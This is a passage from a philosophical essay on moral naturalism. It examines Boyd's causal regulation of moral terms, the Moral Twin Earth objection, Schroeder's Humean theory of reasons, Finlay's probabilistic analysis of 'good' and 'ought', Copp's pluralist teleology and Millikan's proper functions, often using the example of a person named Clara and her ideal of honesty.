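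Oliveira and Perrine consider a possible counterexample about envy. On one theory, an envious person tends to feel inferior when someone outdoes her at something she cares about, and a psychologist could easily test that. But they reply that the psychologist might confirm that people have this tendency and still deny that those people have any moral property.

Boyd would dispute their account of the history, since he believes that people learned what was wrong with slavery partly from the results of early democracies, which were experiments of a kind, though no scientist designed them. He can also answer the point about envy. Once doctors have measured everything that makes up a patient's health, there is no further property of health to look for. Likewise, if goodness is the cluster, someone who measures the cluster has measured goodness. The psychologist seems to have left something out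 only if moral properties are over and above natural ones, which Sturgeon denies.

But this answer presupposes that goodness *is* the cluster. Researchers could find out whether democracy helps people meet their needs without learning whether meeting needs is what makes a society good. Boyd bases the connection between meeting needs and goodness on a theory of how the word "good" gets its reference.

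### How a property can regulate a word

Boyd thinks, roughly, that a word refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. He rejects the idea that people refer to a property by having a correct definition of it in mind. The mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases, the handing down of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. When they are in place, the property *causally regulates* the use of the word. Brogaard and Slote describe Boyd's theory as one in which a chain of speakers leads back to the first use of a moral word, but this omits the tendency toward truth, which matters a great deal to some replies to his critics.

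On this theory, people can refer to goodness while being badly wrong about it. Most people have probably believed that morality depends on God, which Boyd thinks is false. But before Darwin, almost all biologists believed that God had designed each species, and they still learned a great deal about species. Boyd argues that facts about human needs have similarly regulated how people use "good". We identify the moral words of a foreign language by looking for words that people use to discuss human benefit and harm.

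A Marxist might object by pointing to the divine right of kings. In the sixteenth century, the well-being of kings and aristocrats seems to have regulated talk of rights far more than anyone else's well-being did. Boyd replies that the doctrine could serve kings only because people already connected rights with their own needs. He compares it to racist theories of intelligence, which could justify oppression only because "intelligence" was a familiar word for a real trait.

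The reply shows that ordinary needs had some influence on moral language, but not that they had the most. People have also used moral words to enforce obedience, rank and purity. If several properties regulate a word's use to some degree, Boyd must explain why the word refers to the one he favours.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons produced the most influential objection to causal regulation in the early 1990s. They adapted Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, because a different substance regulates the use of each. Väyrynen sets out the moral version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*.

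1. Suppose that on Earth a consequentialist property, such as maximising happiness, regulates the use of "good".
2. The people of Moral Twin Earth also have a word "good". They use it to evaluate actions, people and institutions, they normally try to do what they call good, and they give it special importance in deciding how to act.
3. But a different property regulates their word. They call an action good if they could will that everyone act in the same way.
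4. If causal regulation determines reference, the two words refer to different properties.
5. An Earthling says that killing one innocent person to save many would be good, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not. Given step 4, both could be right, just as a Twin Earthling would be right to say that our lakes contain no "water" in his sense.
6. But the two of them plainly disagree about what is good.
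7. So causal regulation does not determine what "good" refers to.

What seems to make the two words equivalent is the part they play in people's decisions, which Boyd's account of reference does not mention.

Realists have challenged the argument at several points. Step 5 assumes that people who disagree must be talking about the same property, which Väyrynen notes is controversial. If one person resolves to save the many and another resolves to stop her, they are in conflict even if they use words differently.

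J. L. Dowell questions the evidence for step 6. Linguists can learn what English words mean from the judgments of English speakers because those speakers have mastered the language, but nobody has mastered the language of Moral Twin Earth. In a 2016 paper, Dowell argues that competence in our own language gives us no special insight into what words refer to in a hypothetical one, so our impression that the two speakers disagree is not evidence about reference. This is a reasonable warning about an exotic case, but Boyd may find it awkward to rely on, since he too appeals to how we recognise moral words in other languages. He could answer that those are real languages, which translators can learn.

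Väyrynen accepts the intuition as evidence but argues that Boyd's actual theory is consistent with it. Horgan and Timmons take regulation to depend only on which property people's use of "good" happens to follow. Boyd also requires that the causes of this use tend to lead people to learn more about the property. On his theory, "good" refers to moral goodness only if at least some people are fairly reliable at finding out what is good and what they say reflects this.

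Väyrynen then asks what would happen if both communities kept reasoning about what is good, free from bias and bad luck. If they came to agree, then on Boyd's theory the same property was very probably regulating both words from the start, and the communities had different theories of it, as scientists often do. The words would then have the same reference, as Horgan and Timmons say intuition requires.

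Now suppose the two communities never came to agree. If moral realism is true, at most one of them was getting closer to the truth about moral goodness, and something must explain why the other was not. Perhaps "good" did not play the same part in both communities' lives. Perhaps one community began with so many false beliefs that it could not correct them. Or perhaps its methods were suited to learning about some other property, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness", and it was doing so successfully. In each case, he argues, it is no longer clear that both communities' words refer to moral goodness, so there is no clear intuition for Boyd's theory to contradict.

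This reply corrects a misreading of Boyd, and it works well if the communities would eventually agree, but it is less persuasive if they would not. If the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth became experts on quoodness and continued to praise, blame and imprison people according to it, many readers would still feel that we and the inhabitants disagree about how to live. Väyrynen could reply that this feeling is about conflict, not reference. But then Boyd's theory of reference, even if correct, would not settle the conflict.

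### Knowing what is good and deciding what to do

Sharon Street raised a similar worry about the Cornell realists in 2006. She wrote that if another community's "good" picks out a different property from ours, no standard independent of both communities' evaluative attitudes could determine whose sense of the word is better. Timothy Williamson answers her in *Good as Usual* (2025). His main reply, according to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), is that both communities could be expressing truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Williamson adds that the two could still disagree about whose word marks the more natural distinction, meaning the one that better matches the real divisions in the world.

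Clarke-Doane thinks this is correct, and cites Boyd's remark that the subject of moral inquiry in each community would be independent of its theories and beliefs. But Boyd made that remark about a pessimistic possibility he considered, in which human goods cannot all be combined and different societies settle into incompatible ways of life. He said moral language would still describe real facts in that case, but moral realism as people ordinarily understand it would be false. So Boyd wanted more than Williamson's reply provides, because he wanted a single subject about which the communities could learn from each other.

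Clarke-Doane's own objection is that even complete knowledge of the moral facts would not settle what to do. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. Suppose also that another community's counterpart of "ought", which we can write as "ought-twin", picks out a different property, and that we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide whether to kill. It would not help her to learn that she ought to do what she ought to do, because it is equally true that she ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do. Nor would it help to learn which property the English word "ought" refers to.

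A realist might say that the right guide is whichever property is more natural in Williamson's sense. Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out foods containing a certain chemical element. That word would mark the more natural distinction, but no one would conclude that the community using it had better taste.

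A realist might instead say that knowing what one ought to do is the same as having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if this "settling" is another fact, there is also a fact about settling-twin, and the same problem arises. If it is a commitment and not a fact, the realist has conceded that knowledge alone does not settle what to do. He concludes that the only way to avoid the problem is to explain judgments about what we ought to do in terms of deciding what to do, as some expressivists do.

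The argument applies equally to facts about Parfit's irreducible reasons, so it does not favour non-naturalists. It also sets a very high standard, because a person may still have to decide what to do however much she knows. A naturalist can accept this and still hold that facts about goodness should *influence* the decision. But the naturalist must then explain why goodness should influence us and goodness-twin should not. Boyd can appeal only to human needs and to the sympathy that makes people care about one another's needs.

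### Ideals as hypotheses about human needs

Boyd argues that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. We observe ourselves and how people fare under different arrangements. He compares moral intuitions to an experienced chemist's hunches, which are worth something because she has absorbed much roughly correct theory. People therefore need some roughly true moral beliefs to start from. Boyd thinks evolution makes it unsurprising that they had such beliefs, since creatures who could not recognise their own basic needs would not have done well. By contrast, early chemists were largely lucky to guess that matter consists of particles.

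Much of the evidence comes from what Boyd calls social experiments, most of them unplanned. He says people could not have understood how democracy helps to hold human goods together before the first limited democracies existed, and that they needed the insights gained from these to see how peculiar slavery was. Writing in the 1980s, he thought socialist societies were only beginning to provide data about equality.

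Boyd does not discuss personal ideals, but his account extends easily to Clara's. Her ideal of honesty amounts to a hypothesis that people's needs for friendship, cooperation and control over their own lives are better met where people tell one another the truth. She can test it against her own friendships and what she knows of societies where nobody trusts anyone. If she stops telling even polite lies and finds that she is humiliating her friends, she has evidence that her ideal was too strict, since courtesy also helps to hold the goods together.

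In some ways this accounts for Clara's ideal better than Railton's wants/interests mechanism does. She can learn from other people's experience, reason about it and reach a conclusion that conflicts with what she wants. Her ideal can also be correct even if nobody around her shares it.

The account requires some way to tell whether a social experiment has succeeded. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, imagines inviting Plato and Aristotle to tea. Aeroplanes and modern medicine would convince them that our scientists had discovered something, because they could see, without knowing our theories, how hard these things were to achieve. But Aristotle approved of slavery and Plato deplored democracy, so they would not be impressed to hear that we had abolished slavery and spread democracy. Lenman argues that if history had gone the opposite way, people would now regard the growth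 of slavery as moral progress.

Boyd can partly answer this, because his standard is whether people's needs are met, and a slave's hunger and loneliness do not depend on Aristotle's opinion of slavery. But Aristotle could admit that slaves have unmet needs and still deny that those needs matter as much as citizens' needs. Observation can show what each person lacks, but it is hard to see how it could show that everyone counts equally. In a 2003 paper that Lenman quotes, Boyd claims only "hypothetical normative import" for theories of the good, meaning that they show how to classify things if one wants to achieve the aims of moral practice. Lenman asks what makes those aims correct.

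Believing a hypothesis also differs from having an ideal. A chemist whose results do not fit her hypothesis considers changing the hypothesis, whereas Clara tries to change her behaviour when it does not fit her ideal. A sociologist could accept all of Clara's hypothesis about honesty and go on lying without any sense of failure. Sympathy might explain why Clara minds when her lies hurt someone, but she also counts it as a failure when she deceives a stranger who will never find out and for whom she feels no sympathy.

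In the 2003 paper, Boyd separates the study of what "good" refers to from the process by which we satisfy ourselves that we admire the things it refers to. According to Lenman, Boyd says little about how that process works. Clara is engaged in this process when she asks whether honesty deserves the effort she is putting into it.

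## Reducing reasons and oughts to desires, ends and social needs

Railton and Boyd try to show that goodness is natural, then use facts about human psychology to explain why anyone should care about it. Mark Schroeder, Stephen Finlay and David Copp try to say in natural terms what reasons and oughts themselves are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular view in recent years has been that all other normative facts, including facts about goodness, obligation and virtue, depend on facts about reasons. If that is right, a naturalist who can reduce facts about reasons to natural facts can reduce the other normative facts too.

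Schroeder starts from what individuals want, Finlay from any end at all, and Copp from the problems people face in living together. The strict definition of moral naturalism requires moral facts to be independent of everyone's attitudes. Copp's theory meets this requirement, but Schroeder's does not, because he thinks every reason depends on someone's desires. Still, a person can be mistaken about the reasons she has on Schroeder's theory, just as she can be mistaken about her interests in Railton's sense.

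### Ronnie, Bradley and the party

Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. Both have an invitation to a party tonight where there will be dancing. This fact seems to be a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and what explains the difference must be something about their psychologies. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, uses the name "Humean Theory of Reasons", after the philosopher David Hume, for the view that every reason has the same kind of explanation as Ronnie's. His own version, which he defended in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), is as follows:

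A fact R is a reason for someone to do A exactly when she desires some outcome p and R helps explain why her doing A would promote p.

To promote an outcome is to make it more likely than it already was. Ronnie wants to dance, and going to the party would make it more likely that he does. The fact that there will be dancing at the party helps explain why, so it is a reason for him to go. It is not a reason for Bradley to go, because it doesn't explain how going would promote anything Bradley wants.

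On this account, Ronnie's desire is a *background condition*, which must be in place for the dancing to be a reason but is not part of that reason. Schroeder argues in *Slaves of the Passions* that people who deliberate well think about their reasons but need not think about their desires. A man who wants coffee may just think "there is coffee at the Mill" and set off. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that if the man also reminded himself that he likes coffee, his thinking would be plodding but not bad. Perhaps the shorter thought is shorthand for the longer one. If so, Schroeder has misidentified the reason, but reasons could still depend on desires.

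Schroeder claims that to have a desire related to the facts in this way *is* to have a reason. On his view, the dancing is a reason for Ronnie without any further norm requiring him to satisfy his desires. This lets Schroeder avoid a dilemma that he thinks arises if we explain Ronnie's reason by a basic reason everyone has to do what serves their desires. If that basic reason also depends on a desire, the explanation is circular. If it doesn't, there is at least one reason that desires do not explain, and the Humean theory is false.

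### Reasons to eat a car

Under Schroeder's definition, very many things count as reasons. A car contains some nutrients that its owner presumably wants, so the owner has a reason to eat it. Someone with a strange desire to count blades of grass has a reason to count them. Schroeder accepts these results and tries to explain why they sound false. People normally mention a reason only if it is worth considering, so saying "there is a reason to eat your car" suggests that the reason is serious. He thinks the statement is true but misleading, since the reason has almost no weight.

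This reply requires that a reason can have very little weight even when the desire behind it is strong and the act would fully satisfy that desire. Schroeder therefore rejects *Proportionalism*, the view that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire and to how well the act promotes the desire's object. He holds that a reason's weight is the weight it is correct to place on it, which depends on reasons that everyone who deliberates would share. If deliberators share reasons to discount the grass-counter's project, he has little reason to pursue it, even if he is obsessed with it.

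The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that Schroeder can reject Proportionalism so completely. To adapt the reviewer's example, suppose Ronnie already has a 50% chance of dancing tonight. Phoning one friend would lower it to 49%, and phoning another would raise it to 51%. On Schroeder's definition, only the second call has a reason in its favour, so Ronnie has more reason to make that call than the first. The same holds for any two acts that would give Ronnie different chances of dancing, if we choose a starting chance between them. The reviewer concludes that the weight of a reason must vary with how well the act promotes the desire.

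That conclusion seems too strong, because in each of these cases one of the two reasons doesn't exist. When both exist, Schroeder could say that something else determines which is stronger. But it would be odd if Ronnie had more reason to make the second call when his starting chance was 50%, and more reason to make the first when it was 10%, even though neither call had become more or less likely to get him dancing.

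Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, raises a different difficulty, about what reason Ronnie has to dance once he has reached the dance floor. Schroeder's definition requires a fact that explains why dancing would make it more likely that he dances. The best candidate Bedke can find is the fact that by dancing Ronnie makes it the case that he dances, which nobody would offer as a reason. A desire for exercise could supply a better one, but Bedke asks us to imagine that Ronnie cares about little except dancing. A more traditional Humean can say that Ronnie has a reason to dance because he wants to, or would enjoy it. The difficulty is a serious problem for Schroeder's account of which facts are reasons, though it does not show that reasons are independent of desires.

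### Moral reasons for people who don't care

Suppose Katie needs help. Most people think this gives anyone a reason to help her, whatever that person wants. If all reasons depend on desires, it is hard to see how this could be true. As Schroeder notes, some philosophers conclude that nothing is really wrong, others that acts are wrong only relative to people who have the right desires, and others that an act can be wrong even for someone who has no reason to avoid it.

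In his book, Schroeder tries to avoid all three conclusions by making promotion a very weak relation. If Mary wants new shoes, he argues, she has a reason to believe the truth about any subject, because an error about almost anything might somehow keep her from getting them. Similarly, Katie's need might explain how helping her would promote some desire that each person has, though not the same one for everyone. The reason could still be weighty, because its weight does not depend on how strong the desire is or how well helping promotes it.

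McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, objects that such a weak relation would also produce reasons for the opposite conduct. He notes that false beliefs, too, can promote a person's desires. Suppose I am looking for my keys, which are in the kitchen, and wrongly believe that Amy has them. If I also wrongly believe that she is in the kitchen, I will go there and find them, whereas knowing where she really is would lead me elsewhere. McPherson suspects that if Katie's need explains how helping her would promote everyone's desires, it will also explain how harming her would. The threatened result, which he calls "explosion", is that every fact gives everyone a reason to do everything.

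Explosion would undermine Schroeder's account of weight, because he explains weight by shared reasons. If everyone shared reasons to give each consideration every possible weight, no weight would be more correct than another. He could then no longer dismiss the reason to eat a car as having very little weight.

In his *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (2010), Schroeder concedes that he does not know whether "this tightrope walk can be carried off", though he thinks a more careful definition of promotion might help. He also limits what he needs to explain. Young children and some intelligent animals seem to act for reasons, but it is doubtful that moral reasons apply to them with the same force. So perhaps moral reasons need apply only to *moral agents*, and a desire that all moral agents share could explain those reasons.

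Schroeder suggests that moral agents have some social desire, such as a desire for esteem or love, or just a desire not to be despised. Other people have reasons to expect them not to act wrongly, and anyone with such a desire has a reason to live up to legitimate expectations. He does not think this could be a complete explanation, and hopes that several overlapping explanations will together explain why moral agents have reasons not to act wrongly.

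This makes moral reasons easier to explain but less secure. A swindler who does not mind being despised would not be a moral agent and, like a small child, would have no moral reasons. Yet we blame the swindler and not the child. The suggestion also does not yet cover Clara's lie to a stranger who will never find out, since people who want esteem can often get it by seeming honest.

### What a desire can explain about thought

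Schroeder places few conditions on which desires create reasons. In the official version of his theory, even desires that rest on ignorance do. He says he could easily count only informed desires, as Railton does, provided he did not use a normative term to say which desires qualify. Other philosophers set stricter conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Christine Korsgaard's argument that a desire gives someone a reason only if its object is valuable or leads to something valuable. It also describes a proposal, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's work, that a desire gives no reason if it is undermined by the person's higher-order desires (desires about what to desire).

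Schroeder can also criticise desires by asking what people have most reason to desire. Clara's strong wish to avoid embarrassment may give her a weaker reason than her faint wish to be honest. So she was right to think that knowing which desire was stronger would not settle which to act on. But Schroeder's account of why one reason is weightier than another depends on reasons that all deliberators share, and explosion threatens that part of the theory.

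His account of desire also helps explain why people see things as reasons. As McPherson describes it, Ronnie's desire to dance partly consists in a tendency to notice facts, such as that there is dancing at the party, and for these facts to strike him as reasons. The same desire helps make it true that they *are* reasons, so it is no accident that such impressions are often right. Railton's wants/interests mechanism does not explain these impressions.

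McPherson points out that Schroeder's explanation works only for a person's own reasons. It can strike me that you have a reason to help Katie, just as it can strike me that I do, but my desires do not consist in a tendency to notice what would serve yours. Schroeder admits the asymmetry and says it has long bothered him. He suggests that perhaps we see directly that there is a reason to *expect* you to help, and infer from this that you have a reason to help.

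The account also takes for granted that Ronnie can think of a fact as a reason. Clara's desire to be honest may explain why she sees an excuse's being false as a reason to correct it, but the theory does not explain why she treats honesty as a standard for her other desires rather than just another thing she wants.

### Good for what?

For Schroeder, Ronnie has no reason to go to the party unless he wants something that going would promote. Finlay believes that "good" and "ought" do not depend on anyone's wanting anything, but only on some end, which is simply a possible outcome. In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), he analyses "it is good for end *e* that *p*" as a claim about probability:

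*e* is more likely given *p* than given not-*p*, or P(*e* | *p*) > P(*e* | not-*p*).

Suppose Clara is late to meet a friend and can either tell the truth or make up an excuse. The friendship has an 80% chance of lasting if she tells the truth and a 60% chance if she doesn't, so telling the truth is good for the end of keeping the friendship. But she has only a 20% chance of avoiding embarrassment tonight if she tells the truth, and a 70% chance if she doesn't, so telling the truth is not good for the end of avoiding embarrassment.

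Finlay also explains "ought" by probability, and thinks it has the same basic meaning in advice as in predictions such as "the train ought to be here by now". Roughly, someone ought to do an act for the sake of an end if, supposing the end comes about, she is more likely to have done that act than any alternative. If Clara were equally likely to tell the truth or make an excuse, and the friendship lasted, there would be about a 57% chance that she had told the truth, so she ought to tell the truth if she is to keep her friend.

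The calculation must leave out Clara's own habits. If she makes excuses nine times out of ten and the calculation includes that habit, there is only about a 13% chance that she told the truth in the cases where the friendship lasts. She then ought to make excuses, by this calculation, merely because she usually does.

All of this is natural, since a statistician could in principle find out what is good for an end without judging whether the end is worth pursuing. Finlay can also explain how people can make normative judgments, because anyone who can estimate what leads to what can judge that honesty is good for friendship. But the same condition makes poison good for murder, and people don't usually have an end in mind when they say murder is wrong.

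### Moral claims that name no end

Finlay answers that the context supplies the end. Someone who says "it's raining" usually means that it is raining where she is, though she mentions no place. Similarly, people who share an end don't need to mention it. Two doctors can discuss what they ought to do next without adding "if the patient is to recover".

A speaker may also leave the end out when she knows that her listener does not share it. If she tells a torturer "you ought to stop", her claim is relative to an end of her own, such as preventing suffering. By not adding "if people are not to suffer", she refuses to treat that end as optional and puts pressure on him to accept it. On this view, the apparently unconditional force of moral claims comes from how people use them in conversation, while the words themselves still refer to probabilities and ends. Finlay borrows from expressivists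 the idea that moral talk conveys what speakers favour, but he thinks moral claims are true or false in the ordinary way.

Disagreement is a problem for this account. Suppose an abolitionist says slavery is wrong, relative to the end that everyone's needs count equally, and a slaveholder says it isn't, relative to the end of preserving his society's ranks. Both could be speaking truly. Finlay can say that they disagree in what they prefer and that each uses moral language to press his preference on the other. This explains why they argue, but the abolitionist thought he was denying what the slaveholder *said*. The case resembles Moral Twin Earth, although here the two speakers could belong to the same family.

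This theory also makes it hard to criticise ends. Any end is trivially good relative to itself, since it is certain to come about if it comes about and certain not to if it doesn't. That is as true of a swindler's ambition as of Clara's honesty. We can criticise one end relative to another, as when we say that swindling is bad for trust, but the swindler can ask why he should judge by trust. Finlay would reply that the question is incomplete if the swindler has no end in mind. Many people will feel that when Clara asks which desire to act on, her question is complete and she is not asking for a prediction.

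In *Defining Normativity*, Finlay argues that philosophers use "normativity" for many different things, and that Parfit was partly right to say they often talk past one another. In one sense, Finlay explains a great deal, because he shows how facts about probability could make it true that someone ought to do something. But his theory presupposes that people adopt ends and keep them. It explains Clara's reasoning about how to become more honest, but does much less to explain why honesty is an ideal for her rather than just one possible outcome among others.

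### Copp on problems that norms solve

Copp agrees that naturalists must explain normativity, and writes in *Morality in a Natural World* (2007) that we should abandon moral naturalism if someone successfully argues that they cannot. His own explanation starts from problems that people have whether or not they recognise them. In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), he argued that a moral code is justified for a society if it would be rational for the society to choose it, given its needs. The correct code could therefore differ between societies. He extended the approach to other kinds of norm in *Toward a pluralist and teleological theory of normativity* (2009).

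The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two of the problems Copp has in mind. The first, which he calls the *problem of sociality*, is that people need to live in societies to meet their needs and pursue what they value, but conflict and disagreement can make this difficult. Societies cope with it better when their members share a moral code that calls on them to cooperate, avoid force and fraud, and generally not interfere with one another. The second, the *problem of autonomy*, is that people give in to temptation and give too little weight to future benefits and present risks. They cope better if they accept a norm that requires them to efficiently pursue what they need and value.

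Copp calls his theory *pluralist teleology*. It is teleological because it evaluates norms by the problems they help to solve, and pluralist because there are several such problems, each with its own norms.

1. People living together face the problem of sociality.
2. Some moral codes would do more than others to help them cope with it if enough people subscribed to them.
3. The code that would help most forbids deceiving people for one's own convenience.
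4. So it is wrong to deceive people for one's own convenience.

The code need not be the one that people accept, so an entire society can be wrong about slavery. Clara's lie to the stranger is wrong, even if it causes no trouble, because the best code forbids lies of that kind. In this respect Copp's theory resembles *rule utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most happiness. Copp instead judges rules by how well they solve the problem.

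The theory also fits Clara's struggle with herself. If she values honesty, her wish to tell a convenient lie looks like the sort of temptation that creates the problem of autonomy. To subscribe to a norm is, roughly, to have a policy of complying with it, which is more than wanting to do what it requires. This explains why she counts a lie as a failure even when she wanted to tell it. But Copp assumes that people can value things and subscribe to norms. He can explain why it is useful for them to do so, but that doesn't by itself explain how they became able to.

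### When the norms conflict

Suppose Clara could win a promotion she badly needs by telling one lie that no one will discover. The moral code forbids the lie, but the norm of efficiently pursuing what she needs and values might require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the question of what she ought to do, *all things considered*, as a worry about Copp's theory, because each norm addresses a different problem and neither seems to have authority over the other.

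Copp could accept that there is no further fact about what Clara ought to do. This fits the view that people deliberate from several normative standpoints, each with authority only from its own perspective. Brown (2024), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, calls this view scepticism about "ought simpliciter" and tries to resist it by rejecting one of its assumptions. The sceptical position is consistent, and non-naturalists have no easy way to rank morality against self-interest either. But scepticism leaves Clara without an answer when she most wants one. To settle the conflict with a higher norm, Copp would need to find a further problem that this norm solves.

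The theory's ranking of moral codes may also rely on normative assumptions. To say that one code would help a society cope "better" than another, we need to know what counts as coping. Suppose a rigid caste system prevents conflict because the lowest caste has learned not to complain. If coping means only keeping the peace, this society's code might be among the best. If coping also means meeting everyone's needs equally, the caste system fails, but then we have assumed a moral standard that the theory was supposed to explain.

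Copp can partly avoid choosing between these alternatives. The problem of sociality concerns people's ability to meet their needs and pursue their values, so a code that left the lowest caste hungry would not solve the problem for them. This answer uses no moral term, but it does not by itself tell us how to compare a code that helps most people greatly with one that helps everyone a little. A rule for comparing them would be hard to justify without appealing to fairness. The encyclopedia also notes that Copp's view may make some disturbing moral claims contingently true or false. If slavery is wrong because of what would help people live together, it seems that under strange enough conditions it might not have been wrong.

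Copp can use moral norms to criticise almost anything that individuals want, including the swindler's ambitions. He cannot criticise the need to live together in the same way, because his moral norms exist to serve it. Someone who rejects society altogether may therefore ask what its problems have to do with her. The encyclopedia calls this the "so what" challenge and likens it to Moore's open question, since people can raise it against any informative account of normativity. So the challenge does not show that Copp's account is false. *Ethical naturalism and the problem of normativity* (2024) defends naturalism against the charge that it cannot explain normativity, and compares Copp's theory with a Humean one that bases reasons on individual psychology. The Humean has a simple answer to people who ask why they should care, since she appeals only to what they already want. Copp gives up that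 answer so that he can say it is wrong to cheat others even if you care nothing for them.

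## Biological function and natural goodness

In Copp's account, the purposes of norms come from problems that people face together or in governing themselves. Other naturalists look for purposes in living things generally. A heart is for pumping blood, and one that can't pump is failing to do what it is for, though nobody designed it. If natural facts can settle what a heart is supposed to do, perhaps they can also settle what a person is supposed to do.

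### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Larry Wright suggested in 1976 that an organ's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. This is puzzling if taken literally, because an embryo's heart forms before it has pumped anything. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) avoids the puzzle by appealing to earlier hearts. Their pumping kept our ancestors alive long enough to reproduce, and we inherited similar hearts.

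Philosophers call a function of this kind *etiological*, because it depends on a thing's causal history. Millikan's own term is *proper function*. Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing F if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it copies, and it exists because they did F.
2. It is the product of something that itself has the function of doing F, and that normally does F by making things of this kind.

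In *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, Millum (2006) illustrates both conditions with sparrows. Their mottled feathers have the function of camouflage because similar feathers hid earlier sparrows from predators. A nest has the function of protecting chicks because the behaviour that produces it has that function.

A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, since its function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what it can do now. A trait can also have a function that it usually fails to perform. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. By contrast, clouds produce rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that never rains has not malfunctioned.

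Suppose that molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of you. Millikan accepts that the copy's heart would have no function, because it has the wrong history, and so could not be defective. This sounds wrong to many people. She compares the case to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to mislead people who use the word "gold" correctly. Her theory is about what purposes are, not what the ordinary word means, so the strangeness of the result does not refute it. But the result does matter if we want functions to explain what is good for someone.

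### What a thermostat lacks

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm. Like the marble that Bedau used against the cyberneticians, it returns to the same state after a disturbance, and some philosophers have tried to explain purpose by such tendencies. Millikan objects that such tendencies cannot explain failure. If the thermostat's sensor breaks, it no longer tends to keep the room at any temperature, so if its goal depended only on its present tendencies, it would have no goal to fail to reach. We call it broken because someone made it to control the temperature, which is a fact about its history.

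Suppose a thing's goal is what it tends to bring about under *normal* conditions. Millikan concludes that to say what is normal for a mouse, we must refer to the conditions in which the tendencies of earlier mice actually helped them to survive. We need some restriction on conditions because mice tend to run from cats, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The restriction must depend on the kind of animal, since being under water is normal for a shark. Normal conditions can't be the ones most such animals are in, because if we threw every mouse except one, whom Millikan calls Amos, into outer space, Amos's main tendency under normal conditions would be to explode. They also can't be the conditions in which a mouse would do best, since those include a world without cats.

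This is a good argument that malfunction depends on history. It doesn't show that the history must involve natural selection, since the thermostat's purpose comes directly from its maker's intentions. Millikan thinks those intentions have proper functions too.

### Beliefs, desires and their jobs

A shopper can use a list of groceries to guide what she buys or to record what she has bought. If a shopping list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the mistake is in the bag, whereas if an inventory doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Millikan takes this example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and calls the two kinds of representation *directive* and *descriptive*. Desires are directive and beliefs are descriptive.

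A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help someone stay dry in the way it is supposed to only if the umbrella is there. A desire's function is to guide a person to bring about what she desires. Most desires may never succeed in this, just as most blinks don't protect the eye from anything. The theory therefore allows a physical state to be about something that doesn't exist, or to aim at something that never happens, without assuming that anyone already understands what the state means.

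Millikan argues that a desire none of our ancestors had can still have a function. She compares it to the skin of a chameleon, which has a mechanism for matching its surroundings. On a background that no chameleon has ever met, the skin may take on a new pattern, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal. Similarly, a general mechanism for forming desires can give a function to a new desire, such as a desire to climb Mount Everest backward.

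Millikan says that the mechanism that produces desires also has a function, which is to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit the organism. The desire and the mechanism can therefore fail separately. When Railton's dehydrated traveller, Lonnie, gets the milk he craves, his desire has served its function, but the mechanism has not, because milk makes his condition worse. Millikan can thus criticise a desire without asking what a fully informed Lonnie would want. But in her theory, the benefits that determine the mechanism's function are those that explain why such mechanisms spread, and Lonnie may have more reason to care about other things.

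She also discusses a more primitive kind of representation, which describes and directs at once. A hen's food call signals food to her chicks and brings them to it. When a parent says "we don't eat peas with our fingers", the child learns both what people do and what to do. Millikan suspects that people understand social roles such as "what teachers do" in the same way, and that this helps hold societies together. Such representations may explain how a child comes to follow a custom without reasoning about it. Clara's ideal of honesty is different, because she uses it to direct her behaviour while knowing that it does not describe her.

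Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, disputes Millikan's claim that there is no interesting distinction between biological and intentional purposes. She allows that intentions, and the brain mechanisms behind them, plausibly have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful *only* because of these functions. On her view, an agent's intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense and the mechanisms in the ultimate, evolutionary sense, and proximate purposes do not reduce to ultimate ones. When Clara corrects an excuse, for example, her purpose is to be honest, whatever evolution selected her brain to do.

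### Is malfunction the norm we were looking for?

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) explains that she chose the word "proper" in "proper function" for its old sense of "one's own", and did not mean it to prescribe or evaluate anything. She calls proper functions normative, but by a norm she means any measure from which things can depart, even an average.

Parfit and other critics argue that having a biological function does not by itself make a fact about a trait normative, because a normative fact counts in favour of doing something. Natural selection can determine what a trait is for without determining what anyone should pursue. A tapeworm that can't attach itself to a gut is malfunctioning, but this gives nobody a reason to help it. Suppose that jealousy spread because it kept rivals away from our ancestors' mates. A jealous man who learned this would know what jealousy is for, but he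 would still have to decide whether to read his wife's letters.

The accidental double suggests that reasons don't require functions either. If its heart began to fail, it would seem to have a reason to see a doctor, even though its heart has no function on Millikan's account. Millikan could reply that the double cannot want to live, because real desires also need the right history. But if the double can suffer, it is hard to believe that its history determines whether its suffering matters.

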